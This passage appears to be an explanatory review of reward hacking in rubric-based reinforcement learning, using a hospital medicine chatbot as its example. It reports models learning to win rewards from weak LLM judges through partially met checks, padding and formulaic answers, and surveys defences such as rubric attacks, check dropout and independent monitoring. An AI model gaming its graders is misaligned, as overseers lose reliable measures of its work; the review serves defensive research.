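In each run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on either about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. A training judge read the whole rubric in one call and gave a verdict on every check, and the weighted sum of the verdicts was the reward. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others.

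A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same checks, but its grades did not affect the reward. Any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's therefore came from differences in their verdicts, not from the rubric.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions it hadn't trained on. They looked only at checks that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous test. For each check k on each question, let N_k be 1 if the pass is new and U_k be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With weights w_k, the exploitation rate is

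Σ w_k N_k U_k / Σ w_k N_k,

the share of new passes, by weight, that the panel unanimously rejects. If a model newly passes 100 equally weighted checks and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39 per cent.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
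| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Starting from a larger model didn't help. In medicine, the rate rose by about 25 points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

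Some false new passes can occur without exploitation. A judge that scores borderline answers inconsistently will produce some new passes even if the model hasn't changed, and these will make up a larger share of all new passes once real improvement slows. But inconsistent scoring wouldn't steadily raise the weak judge's score while the panel's stayed flat.

The figures for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret. It was about as accurate as the panel members when compared with the labels of medical and science experts, so some of the new passes that the panel rejected may have been correct.

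Scores on HealthBench, whose criteria were not used in the reward, support the main result. With the weak judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

### Three kinds of false pass

The four runs produced 53,447 false passes. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three types. The examples here apply them to the hospital's checks:

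| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reply meets only part of the check | 36.0% | Check 4 requires two signs of serious bleeding, and the judge passes a reply that names only black stools |
| The judge fills in something the reply never says | 34.6% | The reply says "ibuprofen isn't a good idea with warfarin", and the judge passes check 1 because the reason is obvious |
| The reply is on the right topic but doesn't make the required point | 29.4% | Check 7 requires a warning about similar painkillers, and the judge passes "be careful with other medicines" |

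The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model evidently produced more and more of the mistakes that the judges were already making.

In a third of all cases, the check joined two conditions and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. Splitting such checks when writing the rubric might prevent many of these errors, though the study didn't test this. Superficial features of an answer can also mislead judges, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*.

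### Good verdicts on an incomplete list

Better verdicts don't solve the second problem. The panel of three models compared the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it didn't.

The ratings given without the rubric suggest why. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had almost tripled in length, and its overall rating fell by 1.02.

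Checks that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight, while checks that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of reward checks that the model satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, but the share of penalty checks it satisfied fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The imbalance in weight may not explain the whole decline, since adding up the verdicts can also cause one. The hospital's list is somewhat better balanced, because checks 8 and 10, which penalise unsupported statements and excess length, make up a fifth of its weight.

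The judges without a rubric still had instructions to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The experiment therefore compares two standards, and these instructions happen to penalise what the rubric encourages. They are probably closer than the rubric to what matters for a worried patient. The disagreement was also much milder on HealthBench's questions, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

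Replacing the weak training judge with the strong one still reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### Several evaluators in the reward

If a model can learn to fool one judge, one possible remedy is to use several. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried this with school maths problems in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Their basic method asks an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" without showing it the right answer, then uses the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "yes" as the reward.

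At first this worked well. A 4-billion-parameter model acting as its own evaluator went from about 30 per cent accuracy to more than 90 per cent, which made it almost as accurate as a model rewarded for matching the correct answers. But when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and had less and less to do with the problems.

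Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, the model itself and three models from other developers:

r = (log p_1 + log p_2 + log p_3 + log p_4) / 4.

Averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities is a fairly strict way to combine them. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29. One low probability can therefore sharply reduce the reward. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted.

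All four evaluators were small and answered the same question, so they were a panel rather than a modular evaluator. The result still gives less reason to hope that a trick that fools one model will fail on another. It also agrees with earlier work on learned reward models. *Rubric Dropout* cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who state in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

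Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding the three extra evaluators. When it was given the correct answer for 10 per cent of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1 per cent it declined only slightly. The hospital could similarly have pharmacists write reference replies to a small share of the training questions and give these to the evaluators. But maths problems have a single right answer, so 1 per cent may not be enough for medical advice.

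Changing what was checked also made a difference. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave models the right answer with each training problem, then a random wrong answer with each test problem. Models rewarded for correct answers tended to justify whatever answer they were given. A model rewarded for solutions that followed logically from the problem was more than 80 per cent accurate. A well-chosen check can apparently prevent a shortcut that adding more evaluators to the old check would not.

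### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can look for weaknesses in a rubric before a model does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a method, RubricArmor, that does this in rounds:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should pass every check despite having a serious fault.
2. The usual judge confirms that the answer passes every check, and a separate quality judge confirms that the fault is real and serious.
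3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The judge confirms that the faulty answer no longer passes every check, and a reviewer confirms that the other valid checks have survived.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three rounds in a row without an accepted change. For the hospital, an attacker might write a reply that advises against ibuprofen and then says it is best taken with food. The repair would add a check for contradictions.

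On nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question favoured the better answer 70.1 per cent of the time. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1 per cent, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best rival method. On one benchmark, the rubrics grew only from an average of 4.4 checks to 4.7, so the improvement came mostly from better checks.

The faulty answers were essential. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing a faulty answer. This fits the finding by Asgari and colleagues that models do badly when they review a rubric without evidence.

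RubricArmor's rubrics also improved training, giving the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models and five measures, though sometimes by a small margin. For the strongest of the three models, the length-adjusted win rate against a standard opponent was 40.0 per cent before training, 41.7 per cent after training with directly written rubrics and 42.4 per cent with RubricArmor's. RubricArmor led on every measure that adjusted for length or style, which Yang and colleagues call indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking, but they didn't measure false passes during training. A model in training may also find faults that the attacker never tried.

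### Dropping checks at random

A check that counts at every training step is a stable target. If a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies "Is the answer well organised?", every step rewards the habit, whatever the bullets contain. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore leave out a random part of the rubric at each step. Let m_k be 1 if the step keeps check k and 0 if it drops it. The reward is then

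R = Σ m_k w_k J_k / Σ m_k w_k.

The same checks apply to all 16 answers to a question. Otherwise, an answer could score higher than the others just because its checks were easier. Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from other datasets, with other rubrics. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model reached 31.2 per cent on this outside test at about step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. The average scores from the stronger judge between steps 400 and 600, in per cent, were:

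| Model size | Subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The largest science model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with half of the checks dropped. The peaks were about equally high, so a team that stopped training at the peak would have gained little from dropout.

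Almost every figure comes from a single training run. The only run repeated was that of the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half of the checks dropped. It averaged 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, which is no better than without dropout. The gains in medicine may therefore be mostly chance, though the larger gains in science are more convincing.

Overlapping checks weaken the method. If the hospital drops five of its ten checks at random, an answer without the bleeding warning still loses points unless checks 1, 4 and 5 all drop out, which happens in one step in twelve on average. That is useful for enforcing the warning, but it also means that a shortcut that satisfies three similar checks rarely loses its whole reward. Yang and colleagues therefore tried *block dropout*, which groups checks with similar wording and drops each group together, so that all three would disappear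 in about half of the steps. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six comparisons they report. However, the largest gain was measured against the weaker of the two ordinary runs just mentioned, and the stronger one beat both block runs.

The hospital should exempt check 1 from dropout, because otherwise the critical warning could be ignored in half of the training steps. Yang and colleagues suggest such exemptions but haven't tested them. Dropping too many checks also does harm. With 60 per cent of them dropped, the 8-billion-parameter medical model scored half a point below the model trained without dropout.

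### Requiring evidence for each pass

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a pass depends on the content that the check requires. They took 1,000 answers from training and had a model delete everything that met a particular check, leaving only generic statements. As the judge, GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0 per cent of the passes it had given before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8 per cent. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but these rates are still worryingly high. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, but the judge passed an answer that only mentioned that guidelines vary by region.

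MetaRubric's main remedy is to have the judge give three scores for each check: whether the reply meets it, whether the reply contains the required information, and whether evidence supports that information. Only the lowest score counts, so a vague reply that gets 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7 on check 1 scores 0.1 for that check.

Between stages of training, the method also adjusts the rubric by giving more weight to kinds of checks that the model often fails and rewriting vague checks. It keeps a new wording only if the resulting verdicts are closer to those of a reference panel. For most tasks, a small reader model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the reply, as a further test.

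On a set of questions about medical research, three models trained with MetaRubric scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points higher than the same models trained with a fixed rubric and a standard training algorithm. But other training algorithms achieved most of this improvement, and MetaRubric beat the best of them by 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Each result comes from one run. Removing the evidence scores lowered results by 1.2 and 2.6 points on two other benchmarks.

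Retraining a model from the start with the finished rubric brought little benefit. It scored 9.0 on HealthBench's hardest questions, compared with 13.0 when the rubric changed during training and 8.8 with no training. If this holds up, repairing a rubric beforehand can't fully replace adjusting it as the model changes.

### A judge that seldom gives false passes

In training, a false pass rewards a bad answer, while a false fail mostly wastes a good one. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a judge designed to put avoiding false passes above almost everything else. The model being trained proposed research ideas, and an idea earned a reward of 1 if it matched the central method of a real paper on the same question, and 0 otherwise.

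Judges were compared on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. Precision is the share of a judge's passes that were correct, and recall is the share of good ideas that it passed. A single call to a judge had a precision of 0.85. The final design used the same model in three roles. Two "analysts" broke the idea into its technical parts and discussed the match, and an "evaluator" read the discussion and decided. This design had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.30.

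The perfect score probably overstates the judge's reliability. Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompting strategies and assessed each change on the same 177 ideas, so some of the success may come from choosing a prompt that happened to suit those ideas. If 60 of the ideas were good, the judge passed only about 18 of them, and 18 correct passes are compatible with a true error rate of up to 15 per cent. The ideas also came from earlier training runs, and a model that trains against the new judge may find new ways to fool it.

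Low recall also harms training. If two of the answers to a question are good, a judge with a recall of 0.30 fails both about half of the time. If it also fails the bad answers, the model learns nothing from that question. If it passes only one of the good answers, training discourages the other.

Experts did judge the trained model's ideas to be better, rating their novelty at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the original model's. But the trained model submitted the best of ten attempts, and Salimi and colleagues didn't train another model with the simpler judge for comparison. Their approach would suit check 1, where a false pass is dangerous, better than the check on tone.

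### Watching a training run

None of these defences makes it safe to rely on the reward alone. In the runs with the weak judge, the reward was still at or near its highest point when training ended, long after the panel's score had peaked. If the hospital trains its chatbot against the ten checks, it should therefore monitor the model with tests that don't affect the reward:

1. *Set aside questions and checks.* Pharmacists choose about 300 patient questions that training won't use and write new checks for them. These should include faults that the training rubric leaves out, such as contradictions and padding.
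2. *Use another judge.* Every 20 to 25 steps, a stronger model from a different family grades the replies on both the training checks and the new ones. If the training judge's score rises and this judge's score on the same checks doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. If both scores rise on the training checks but fall on the new ones, the rubric is probably incomplete.
3. *Compare whole replies.* At the same intervals, the second judge sees the new reply and the original chatbot's reply without a rubric, in both orders, and chooses the one that would serve the patient better.
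4. *Apply a stopping rule.* The hospital fixes the rule before training starts, so that a rising reward doesn't tempt anyone to continue.

The hospital could save the model at every test and stop training after four tests in a row without a new best score on the set-aside checks. It would then keep the best saved version, as long as that version omits the bleeding warning no more often than the original and the judge doesn't clearly prefer the original's replies. With 300 comparisons, chance alone can easily move an even split by 6 percentage points, so a version whose replies win less than 44 per cent of the time is probably worse.

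Comparing whole replies is essential. With the strong training judge, the medical model's HealthBench score kept improving until step 350, so a rule based only on outside checks would have let training continue. But after training, judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on most of the medical questions.

Such monitoring is affordable. In the dropout experiments by Yang and colleagues, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. If each training step used 64 questions with 16 answers each, the training judge would grade 20,480 answers in 20 steps. Having the stronger judge grade 300 replies would cost as much as having the training judge grade 6,000, adding about 30 per cent to the cost of grading. Comparing whole replies would add more.

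*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also offers a signal that needs no second judge. The researchers put the rubric in the model's own instructions, had it write ten answers to each test question, and measured how probable those answers were with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)],

with each logarithm averaged over the words of the answer. Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model comes to write without the rubric what it would write with it. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four runs, so a developer could stop when it stops rising. But it tracks how well answers meet the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete. With the strong judge it was still improving at the end of training, although judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

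The hospital may not need to train its chatbot at all. In the same test, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 on the panel's verdicts when its instructions included the rubric. Without the rubric, the model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. The comparison is uneven because the rubrics contained much of what a good answer should include, and answers that score well this way may also be padded. But the hospital already has a leaflet and a list of checks, and putting both in the chatbot's instructions would be an easy first experiment.

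If the hospital does train the model, pharmacists should read a fresh sample of replies before the new version goes to patients. This is because the second judge may share errors with the first, and choosing the best of many saved versions favours those that happened to score well with it.
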